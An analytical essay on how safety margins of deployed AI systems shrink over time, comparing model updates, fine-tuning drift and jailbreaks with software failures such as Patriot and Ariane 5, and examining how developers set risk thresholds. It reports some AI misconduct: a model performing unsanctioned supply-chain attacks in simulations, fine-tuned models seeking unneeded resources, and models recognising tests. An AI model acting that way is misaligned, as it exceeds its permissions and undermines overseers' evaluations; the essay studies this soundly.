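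The capability margin can also grow if society becomes harder to harm. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. Defenders can use that time to repair software and strengthen other protections, but it may be short. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

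### The developer's own updates

An update changes the weights, which can widen or narrow any of the three margins. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. One task was to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

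Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability, after many readers took this result as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Chen's data support them. The June version called nearly every number composite, and its average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 because it no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to. The March version scored only 60% when it was not asked to reason step by step.

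On programming tasks, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version added formatting marks that stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% passed, so the model had become better at programming. But a business that fed the code straight into its own software would still have seen the code fail and lost its performance margin.

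The same update made GPT-4 safer by some measures. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to each version, and GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%. With a popular jailbreak added, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8% without the jailbreak, though a difference of six questions could be chance. With the jailbreak, both versions of GPT-3.5 answered nearly everything.

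Changes like these tend to come in steps. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months and found that its score on a reading test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Its score for recognising emotions rose from 25% in June to 29% in July, then returned to 25% in September. An operator can't predict a step from the last few scores, as they could with a steady decline.

Operators may not know that a model has been updated, because a provider can attach the same model name to a new version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

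Customers can also change a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further for a particular job. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. He then asked the models about other matters, such as whether they would take resources they didn't need or comply with harmful requests. Harmful advice increased both behaviours far more than correct advice did. In an earlier study that Kaplan cites, even harmless training data weakened a model's safety training.

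One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, and its behaviour changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share grew. A company might switch reasoning off to save money and lose part of its performance margin that day, months after the training that caused the problem. Kaplan caused the drift on purpose in two small models, so his results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

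A new model can also be safer in one respect and less safe in another. GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company that switched its assistant to Astra for its jailbreak resistance would have gained safeguard margin and perhaps lost performance margin.

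### More users and more permissions

A system can become more dangerous while its error rate stays the same, because more people use it. Suppose the hypothetical company set its tolerance at 2% because it received 100,000 harmful requests a month and could accept no more than 2,000 harmful answers. At its actual error rate of 1%, the system gives 1,000. If the number of requests doubles to 200,000, the same rate produces 2,000 harmful answers. The company's limit of 2,000 is now 1% of requests instead of 2%, so the system has no margin left.

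New permissions reduce the performance margin in a similar way, because they make each error more harmful. An assistant that only writes text can give bad advice about a payment, but one with access to a bank account can make the payment itself. Access to new tools may also reduce the capability margin, since it lets the model do things it couldn't do before.

AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* measured how quickly such permissions are spreading by tracking 177,436 published tools that connect AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that let agents act, for example by running code or controlling a browser, rose from about a quarter to 65%. The number of tool servers that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026, and some of those payments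 can't be reversed.

These figures show what people have equipped agents to do, which may be more than agents actually do. The full paper, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), notes that its data don't show whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work, where people can often undo a mistake. The stakes were generally moderate, except in finance.

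Operators often rely on people to approve what an agent does, and that protection can weaken with use. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents and sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had gained. From the least experienced group to the most, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

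The code may simply have improved. To check, the researchers measured the shift separately for each agent, since better code from one agent should produce a larger shift for that agent. This would not detect an improvement if all the agents had improved at once. The reviewers also took longer as they gained experience, which doesn't obviously fit with careless approval, although a growing backlog could explain it. Adding known faults to the code and counting how many the reviewers caught would make it easier to tell whether the reviewers had become careless or the code had improved.

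## How decline in software differs from physical wear

A program gives the same results on its millionth run as on its first if its inputs and the machine are the same. The standard view is therefore that software doesn't wear out, and that its faults are present from the start, each causing a failure when the conditions that trigger it first occur. If so, retesting an unchanged AI system shows whether new conditions have exposed an old weakness, unlike a bridge inspection, which measures how far damage has grown.

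### Old faults in new conditions

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Army Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that part of the sky. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, then converted the count into a number with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion lost a small fraction, and the loss grew with the count. The calculated time was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour and by 0.34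 seconds after 100 hours. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so the search area moved off target by about 7 metres for every hour the computer ran.

Israeli forces had measured a 20% shift in the Patriot's search area after 8 hours. Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud at a 50% shift, which it would reach after 20 hours at that rate (50/20 × 8). The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its search area was off by almost 700 metres. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

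The fault had been in the code all along, although the decline looked very much like wear because it was gradual, came from use and followed a simple law. The fault had mattered little because the Army designed Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour. The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so at 1,500 miles an hour it would be only 40% of what it was for a Scud at 3,750. In the Gulf, the Army left the system running for days and used it against faster targets.

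Nobody used the law to set a limit, so knowing it didn't help. The Army had the Israeli measurements by 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. Officials assumed that other users ran their systems for less than 8 hours at a time, and did not calculate when the system would become useless. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

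The FAA did better with a similar fault in the Boeing 787. Each of the aircraft's generator control units contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. (The counter probably adds one every hundredth of a second, since it would then exceed the limit of a signed 32-bit integer after 248.6 days.) If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode at once, and the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power in flight.

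Boeing discovered the problem in laboratory tests. In an order published in the Federal Register (2015), the FAA told airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. This interval is slightly less than half of the 248 days the counter takes to overflow, so two shutdowns fall due before then, just as Wang's rule allows two inspections before a crack becomes critical. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the shutdowns with new software.

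A software fault unrelated to running time destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the rocket swerved off course and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. In the unit that measures the rocket's movements, this software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The value always stayed within that limit during the relevant part of Ariane 4's flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, which pushed the value over it.

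The unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required. An identical backup had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more, and they used it for this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure, but the engineers kept the function, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

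They had also considered this kind of error, and had protected four of the seven variables that could cause it. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that led to the rocket's destruction, because they thought each was either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but never with the flight path it would follow. The margin had depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, and it disappeared when the same software flew on Ariane 5.

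### Two meanings of software aging

In *Software Aging* (1994), the software engineer David Parnas accepts that a correct program stays correct, but considers this irrelevant. He writes that a program he built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would use it. He describes two causes of aging: "lack of movement", when owners fail to update a program as users' needs change, and "ignorant surgery", when people change a program without understanding its original design. Each such change makes the program harder to understand, so the next change is more likely to introduce a fault.

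The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them (79%), the fault came from a change made after the software was first distributed. This doesn't prove that changing software is riskier than leaving it alone, because other changes may have prevented failures. But a manufacturer that tested only before the first release would have missed the faults behind most of these recalls.

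AI models can age in both of Parnas's ways. A model trained on last year's data is an example of lack of movement, and fine-tuning can be a form of ignorant surgery. Ignorant surgery may be a worse problem for AI than for ordinary programs. A programmer can study a program's original design before changing the code, but as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nobody understands in detail how a learned model works.

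Other researchers use "software aging" for a problem that Parnas treats separately. A program that runs for a long time may fail to release memory it no longer needs, and slow down until it crashes. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed restarting such programs deliberately, preferably when few people are using them. They tried this on systems at AT&T, including one that collected billing data, and worked out when a restart is worth the interruption.

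Suppose a server crashes after about 30 days of continuous running and takes two hours to recover, while a planned restart takes five minutes. Restarting every day would take 150 minutes a month, more than the 120 lost to the crash. Restarting every week would take about 21 minutes a month and prevent the crash. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* extends the work of Huang and colleagues to calculate the schedule with the lowest expected cost. Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* describes a way to estimate the best time to restart directly from data on a system's decline.

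Restart schedules are the closest software equivalent to inspection intervals based on crack growth. They work only if a program becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. If a crash is just as likely on the first day as on the hundredth, restarting interrupts the program without preventing crashes.

Restarting the hypothetical assistant would leave its harmful-answer rate at 1%, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. Restarting might help an agent that works on one task for days, because the long record of its earlier steps can affect what it does next. But restarting doesn't protect against a new jailbreak or a change in what users ask for.

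### Structures and AI systems compared

The table compares typical cases. "AI system" here means a model whose weights stay fixed between updates.

| | Structures | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Does decline follow a known rate law? | Often, because engineers can measure how fast cracks grow in samples of the metal. | No, because it depends on what users, attackers and developers do next. |
| Is it gradual or sudden? | Usually gradual until the final break, because each load extends a crack slightly. | Either. Users' requests may change slowly, but an update or a published jailbreak takes effect at once. |
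| Does use cause it? | Yes, each load adds to fatigue damage. | Not directly, because answering a request leaves the weights unchanged. |
| Can people see it before failure? | Usually, because a crack can be measured before the part breaks. | Only if testers happen to try the inputs that reveal it. |
| Do all copies fail at once? | Rarely, because each has its own flaws and history of loads. | Often, because copies with the same weights share the same weaknesses. |
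| Does an opponent drive it? | Not in ordinary wear, because metal fatigue has no aim. | Often, because attackers search for weaknesses. |
| Does repair restore the old state? | Roughly, because a new part can match the old design. | No, because retraining produces a different model. |

Shared weaknesses make backups less useful. If two units each fail once in 1,000 flights for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same flight only about once in a million flights. Ariane 5's units had the same software and the same flight path, so the backup gave no protection against this fault. A second copy of the assistant would be just as useless as a check on the first. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest pairing a component with one developed independently, but warn that engineers can't assume the two will fail independently. Two AI models from different companies may have learned from much of the same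 text.

Identical copies are also easier to test and repair. A test of one copy of an AI model applies to every copy with the same weights and settings, whereas the fatigue test of one F-111 could not reveal a flaw in another. A developer can also use one update to repair all the copies it runs.

Attackers make past test results a poor guide to future ones. If inspectors found 90% of the cracks in a fleet last year, they will probably find a similar share this year. A test that caught 90% of last year's jailbreaks may catch a much smaller share of this year's, because attackers have had a year to look for methods it doesn't cover and have a reason to keep any they find secret.

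To catch unfamiliar inputs before they cause harm, the National Academies recommend giving each learned component a detector that raises an alarm when an input is too different from what the component can handle. Engineers can test the detector only on unfamiliar examples they already have. Whether its measured accuracy holds after deployment depends on how closely future unfamiliar inputs resemble those examples, which nobody can check beforehand. Aircraft inspectors also miss some cracks, but they can practise on real ones.

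Retraining a model to repair it makes some of the old evidence out of date, as the mixed results of GPT-4's 2023 update showed. The National Academies nevertheless consider retraining necessary wherever a system will keep encountering new things. They want operators to collect examples of whatever is new and extend the system to handle them, which changes the system each time. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, recommends comparing a system that learns during use with its original behaviour after every round of learning. A developer can reload the old weights and get back exactly the old model, which is impossible with a worn aircraft, but the model's users and attackers may have changed since it was tested.

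### Does the engineering comparison mislead?

Ariane 5 is good evidence that treating software as a machine part can be dangerous. The designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which an identical backup can sensibly guard against, so they made the computer shut down whenever it detected an error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board emphasised that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system", and blamed the designers' thinking for turning an error in an unnecessary calculation into the loss of the rocket. Both the main unit and its backup were physically healthy, and their computers could have kept supplying their best estimates.

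Some measures of reliability also don't suit AI well. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, applies the "bathtub curve" to AI. In this model, a new machine fails often, then only occasionally for a long period, then more often as it wears out. The article describes wear-out in AI as the stage when algorithms become obsolete or new data move beyond what the system learned in training. But age alone is a poor guide to when this stage begins, since some of the forecasting models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years.

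The article also suggests measuring the mean time to failure, the average time a system runs before it fails. If the assistant receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and answers 1% of them, it gives a harmful answer about every 43 minutes. With twice as many requests, the time falls to about 22 minutes, although the assistant is no worse. A company could avoid this by counting failures per request, but that rate would still change if users sent different kinds of requests.

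Valiaveedu finds statistics more promising and suggests measuring a fixed neural network's failure probability separately for each range of inputs, such as each band of temperatures from a sensor. Engineers can run far more of these tests than tests of physical parts. This method seems reasonable for a network that controls ventilation, but a company can't divide everything people might ask an assistant into a few ranges. Valiaveedu also recommends a simpler, predictable system that takes over when the risk becomes too high, which would help even if the failure probabilities were wrong.

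Bloomfield and Rushby find engineering useful for reasons that don't depend on wear. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its systems met their safety requirements, and that the failures came from incomplete or mistaken requirements. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt properly with the possible failure of a single sensor. The Patriot and Ariane 5 failures fit this pattern too, because engineers made wrong assumptions about how long Patriot would run and how Ariane 5 would fly.

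Bloomfield and Rushby also explain where the comparison fails. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where people will use it, so the dangers are hard to list. And testers can only try inputs and observe outputs, which gives "very low confidence". They suggest studying representative uses in detail, surrounding the model with checks that engineers can analyse, and frequently updating the case for its safety. This seems the most convincing version of the comparison because it keeps engineering's study of a system's surroundings without assuming that parts decay.

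### What carries over to retesting

Engineers who design for damage tolerance assume that a structure already contains cracks. The Ariane board wanted engineers to treat software the same way, assuming it is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct. No current method can show this for a large AI model, so a company would have to assume the model is flawed for as long as it used it.

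Planning for missed flaws also applies to software, but a second test will probably miss the same flaws unless it differs from the first. The company should vary the requests, the testers and the methods of attack. It should also limit the harm from weaknesses that every test misses, for example by requiring human approval for large payments.

The most useful rule may be to recalculate a bridge's load rating when its traffic changes. The Ariane board recommended including trajectory data in test requirements and explicitly stating every restriction on a piece of equipment. The company could similarly record the conditions in which it measured the 1%, such as the languages, the tools available to the assistant and the number of tokens it could use. It would then need to retest before launching in a new country or connecting the assistant to a payment system, even if the last test was only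 a week ago.

The company cannot calculate the assistant's test interval from a growth law. If the assistant's harmful-answer rate rose by 0.1 percentage points every month, Wang's rule would set a test every five months, half the time the rate would take to reach the tolerance. But the rate does not rise at a fixed speed, as the Boeing 787's counter does. The company should still test at regular intervals, because it may not hear about every change in how people use the assistant. It needs another basis for choosing the interval, such as how much harm it could accept before the next test revealed a problem.

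## How tolerance thresholds are set

The company's 2% tolerance came from the number of harmful answers it could accept, and behind that number lies an amount of harm. Suppose the company decided that its assistant should contribute to no more than 20 serious frauds or injuries a month. It also estimated that one harmful answer in 100 leads to a fraud or injury that would not have happened otherwise. It could then accept 2,000 harmful answers from the 100,000 harmful requests it receives each month:

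tolerance = acceptable harms / (requests × harms per answer) = 20 / (100,000 × 0.01) = 2%

The company can only guess how often a harmful answer leads to harm, because it rarely learns what users do afterwards. If one harmful answer in 50 led to harm, the tolerance would be 1% and the assistant would have no margin left. The figure of 20 is a moral and commercial choice, so no test can confirm it.

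### From a level of harm to a measurable number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same sequence for dangerous abilities. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. A risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, then shows which abilities would exceed that level. Since nobody can list every route to harm, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises starting with a few scenarios. It also recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

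Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried this for hacking. They compare their results with laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For each type of attack, they estimate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

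They calculate this with and without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how freely people can use the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, less than 1 if only vetted customers have access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

The calculation uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's to keep the added harm below $1 billion. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The permitted exposure rises to about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion and falls to about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

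Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves and present the results as illustrative. They also compare a yearly total with a legal limit that applies to a single incident, although many small frauds could add up to $1 billion without any single fraud approaching that amount. Their firmest conclusion is that losses from public access to such a model would exceed $1 billion at every cost of cybercrime in their range.

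Anterola and colleagues base the limit they propose for testers on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on this calculation. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could sometimes complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They write that this limit would stand even if the harm estimates changed. So they use the harm model to explain why hacking ability matters, but they set the limit where they saw a jump in ability.

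The threshold was set at "any success" because someone would have to justify a figure such as 5%. The lower end of a confidence interval must also be above zero, so that one lucky success doesn't decide the result. But with the Clopper–Pearson method used here, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so one lucky success would still be enough. Ten failures wouldn't prove much either, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 6% of such tests.

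For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly describes its estimates of harm from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain. For hacking, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost. It set its thresholds for AI that automates AI research by overall judgement, without trying to calculate the harm.

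### Limits on risk, ability and safeguards

A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. It is closest to what people care about, but nobody can measure risk directly. A *capability threshold* limits what a model can do before its developer has to add safeguards, and a *safeguard threshold* limits how often those safeguards may fail. The assistant's 2% limit is a safeguard threshold, and how strict it should be depends on how dangerous the model's knowledge is.

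METR found capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 company safety policies it compared in 2025, but few of these thresholds contain numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in December 2025 that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, was fairly precise in quantitative terms. Anthropic had not explained how it would measure the speedup.

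Companies can also disagree about the same model because they set limits on different things. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on ability, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. They found no hacking threshold in the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

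Words like "severe" leave much to a company's judgement. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a Tracked Capability Level for "significant" harm and a higher Critical Capability Level for "severe" harm. Frontier Risk objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company does not explain how the two differ in practice.

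Google DeepMind also considers what other companies have released. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, releasing another adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for one release, but total risk grows if every company relaxes its safeguards because others have. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum partly to prevent this.

### How large the margin should be

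Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's Code of Practice (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*), developers define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that their model has not reached. When they judge whether the risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin to cover three uncertainties.

The source of the risk may change, for example because a model's abilities improve after the assessment. Developers can estimate such changes from past improvements, such as the gains AISI got from a better scaffold.

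The assessment itself may be wrong. The Code mentions weak elicitation and the track record of similar assessments. A developer that tested only with a low token limit would need a margin of about sevenfold to cover the gap AISI found between low and high limits on hacking tasks. Testing with the high limit would usually be less burdensome than keeping such a large margin.

Safeguards may also fail because attackers get round them or somebody switches them off. A margin is least useful against these failures. A published jailbreak can cut the safeguard factor a hundredfold, as in the earlier example, and no developer could make its safeguards a hundred times stronger in advance. Several independent layers of protection and quick repairs would help more.

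Measure 4.1 requires an "appropriate" safety margin but gives no figure. Developers have to justify their choice in a report to the EU's AI Office. This flexibility is hard to avoid, because a margin that suits hacking may be useless for biological weapons. But it also lets two companies with very different margins both claim to comply. Measure 4.2 also requires developers to act if it is foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so they need some warning before that point.

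### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical Capability Levels. Reaching an alert threshold signals that the model or a successor might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level its "safety buffer". If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

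The right size for the buffer depends on how much can change between assessments. In its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. A sixfold buffer is modest, because a single new technique of the kind Davidson and colleagues surveyed could use up most of it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework no longer sets a fixed gap between assessments. The company assesses a new model before its first release, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the case for its safety. This avoids unnecessary tests, but outsiders can't calculate whether the safety margin is large enough without knowing how much a model may change before the next assessment.

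The invented company knows when its next test is due, so it can calculate its own alert threshold. If the harmful-answer rate grows by a fraction g each month and the next test is t months away:

alert threshold = tolerance / (1 + g)^t

If growth is 10% a month and tests are three months apart, the threshold is 2% / 1.331 = 1.5%, the figure the company already uses. If the next test is four months away, the threshold falls to 2% / 1.4641, or about 1.37%.

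This would be enough if the company knew the true rate, but a test only estimates it. At a true rate of 1.37%, a test of 10,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. By chance, one test in 20 will give a result at least 0.19 points (1.645 standard errors) too low. For the other 19 to trigger an alert, the company has to lower the alert threshold to 1.37 − 0.19 = 1.18%, or about 1.2%.

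This threshold is close to the assistant's current rate of 1%. Even if the true rate stayed at 1%, about one test in 40 would give a false alarm. With the original set of 1,000 requests, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.8%, which the assistant would already exceed at release. The company therefore needs either the larger test or a shorter wait before retesting.

The growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because the company has to guess it. If growth were 20% a month, the threshold would be 0.96% before any allowance for sampling error, and the company could not safely wait four months. The formula also does not account for a jailbreak published between two tests.

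The 1.2% threshold allows for a changing source of risk and for one kind of assessment error, but not for failing safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks a third of the assistant's harmful answers, and the 1% rate counts only those that get through. Without the filter, the rate would be 1.5%. To allow for the loss of the filter too, the company would have to divide 1.2% by 1.5, which gives 0.8%, and the assistant would fail. The company could reasonably leave the filter out of the calculation if a breakdown would set off an alarm within minutes and stop the assistant, but not if attackers might get past the filter unnoticed.

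### Two limits from xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published two numerical limits in August 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The framework was particularly concerned with events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not derive either limit from those figures.

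A limit of 1 in 20 is less strict than it may sound because attackers can try again. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests however they are worded and answer others every time.

xAI also tests its models on a broader set of requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, in six languages, which xAI sent both with and without jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the newer model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. If it does as well on the restricted biology and chemistry queries, a limit of 5% would give little warning, because its answer rate could rise a long way before xAI had to act.

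xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, still included both limits, but they do not appear in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. The new version refers to risk tiers and a "margin of security" without giving values for them, and bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. xAI had announced plans in both earlier documents to add more thresholds, but outsiders now have no published number against which to check a Grok model.

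### The population stability index

Some operators set a limit on changes in the inputs instead of errors in the answers. The *population stability index*, which is widely used in credit scoring, compares the current mix of inputs with the mix at the time of testing. Operators sort the inputs into groups and calculate:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a group's share at the time of testing, a is its share now, and the sum runs over all the groups. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, one from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and one above 0.25 means a major shift.

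In the earlier example, requests in a language the assistant handles badly grew from one in ten to three in ten, which raised its harmful-answer rate from 1% to 2%. The index for this shift is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27, just above the upper limit. At two in ten, the index would be 0.08, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb, although the harmful-answer rate would have risen to 1.5%.

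The index can also be high when nothing is wrong. If the same share of requests moved between two languages that the assistant handles equally well, the index would again be 0.27, but the harmful-answer rate would stay the same. Small samples also raise the index. With ten groups and two samples of 100 requests each, the index averages about 0.18 by chance alone. The company could take a closer look when the index reaches 0.1 or 0.25, but it should base its tolerance on its own error rates for each group.

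### Are the numbers arbitrary?

AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The LessWrong version calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" because complying with them provides little evidence of safety. It adds that xAI dismissed concerns about Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results on the grounds that people would use the model mainly for programming, although the framework had made no exception for programming models.

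The criticism of MASK is convincing, but it applies more to the choice of test than to the use of numbers. Engineers also rely on conventions, such as the US Air Force's scatter factor of four, which had no exact derivation. They learned where it fell short when an F-111 lost its wing. AI developers have had few disasters that could show whether their limits are too loose, so they have more reason to publish their assumptions and revise them.

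Without numbers, a company must rely on its overall judgement, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The commentator Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sees all the leading developers moving towards such judgements. He thinks this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

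Even an imperfect numerical limit has one advantage over judgement, because outsiders can check whether a company has kept to it. They can only do this if they have access to the test, and xAI's set of restricted queries was internal. A company could publish a limit that obliges it to investigate when crossed, but leave the final decision to judgement. It would then have to explain any decision to continue after crossing the limit.

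### Training to the test

A limit also gives developers a reason to improve the score without improving the system. The invented company could train its assistant to refuse all 1,000 requests in its fixed test. The measured rate would fall to 0%, but the rate on new requests might stay at 1%. For capability thresholds, a developer can lower the score by making less effort to bring out what the model can do.

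Anterola and colleagues try to limit this by choosing tests that independent groups have validated, that bear directly on the risk, and that models have not yet mastered. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the best models already solved about 93% of it. They also want developers to fix the test conditions in advance. A threshold of 50% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, would mean little unless the developer specified the tasks and the set-up. The best published score on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own set-up.

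Secret test requests and outside testers make it harder to train a model specifically to pass the test, but the model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. xAI acknowledged this problem in its 2025 framework. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results. A low rate of harmful answers in testing is therefore better evidence if the company also finds a low rate in a sample of real conversations.

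### Raising the line after a model reaches it

Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Critics could fairly question how useful an alert is if the company can respond to it by changing the threshold.

This concern has arisen in practice. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. The company then revised its framework to assess real-world harm more directly. Under the revised framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored significantly better on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills.

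The revision may have been justified. Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant improvement on a test of practical virology, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found that it mostly saved time. Alerts that go off too early also waste attention, and people learn to ignore them. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, so the change did not immediately weaken protection. By the time of Gemini 4 Argon in 2026, the company could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for biological risks.

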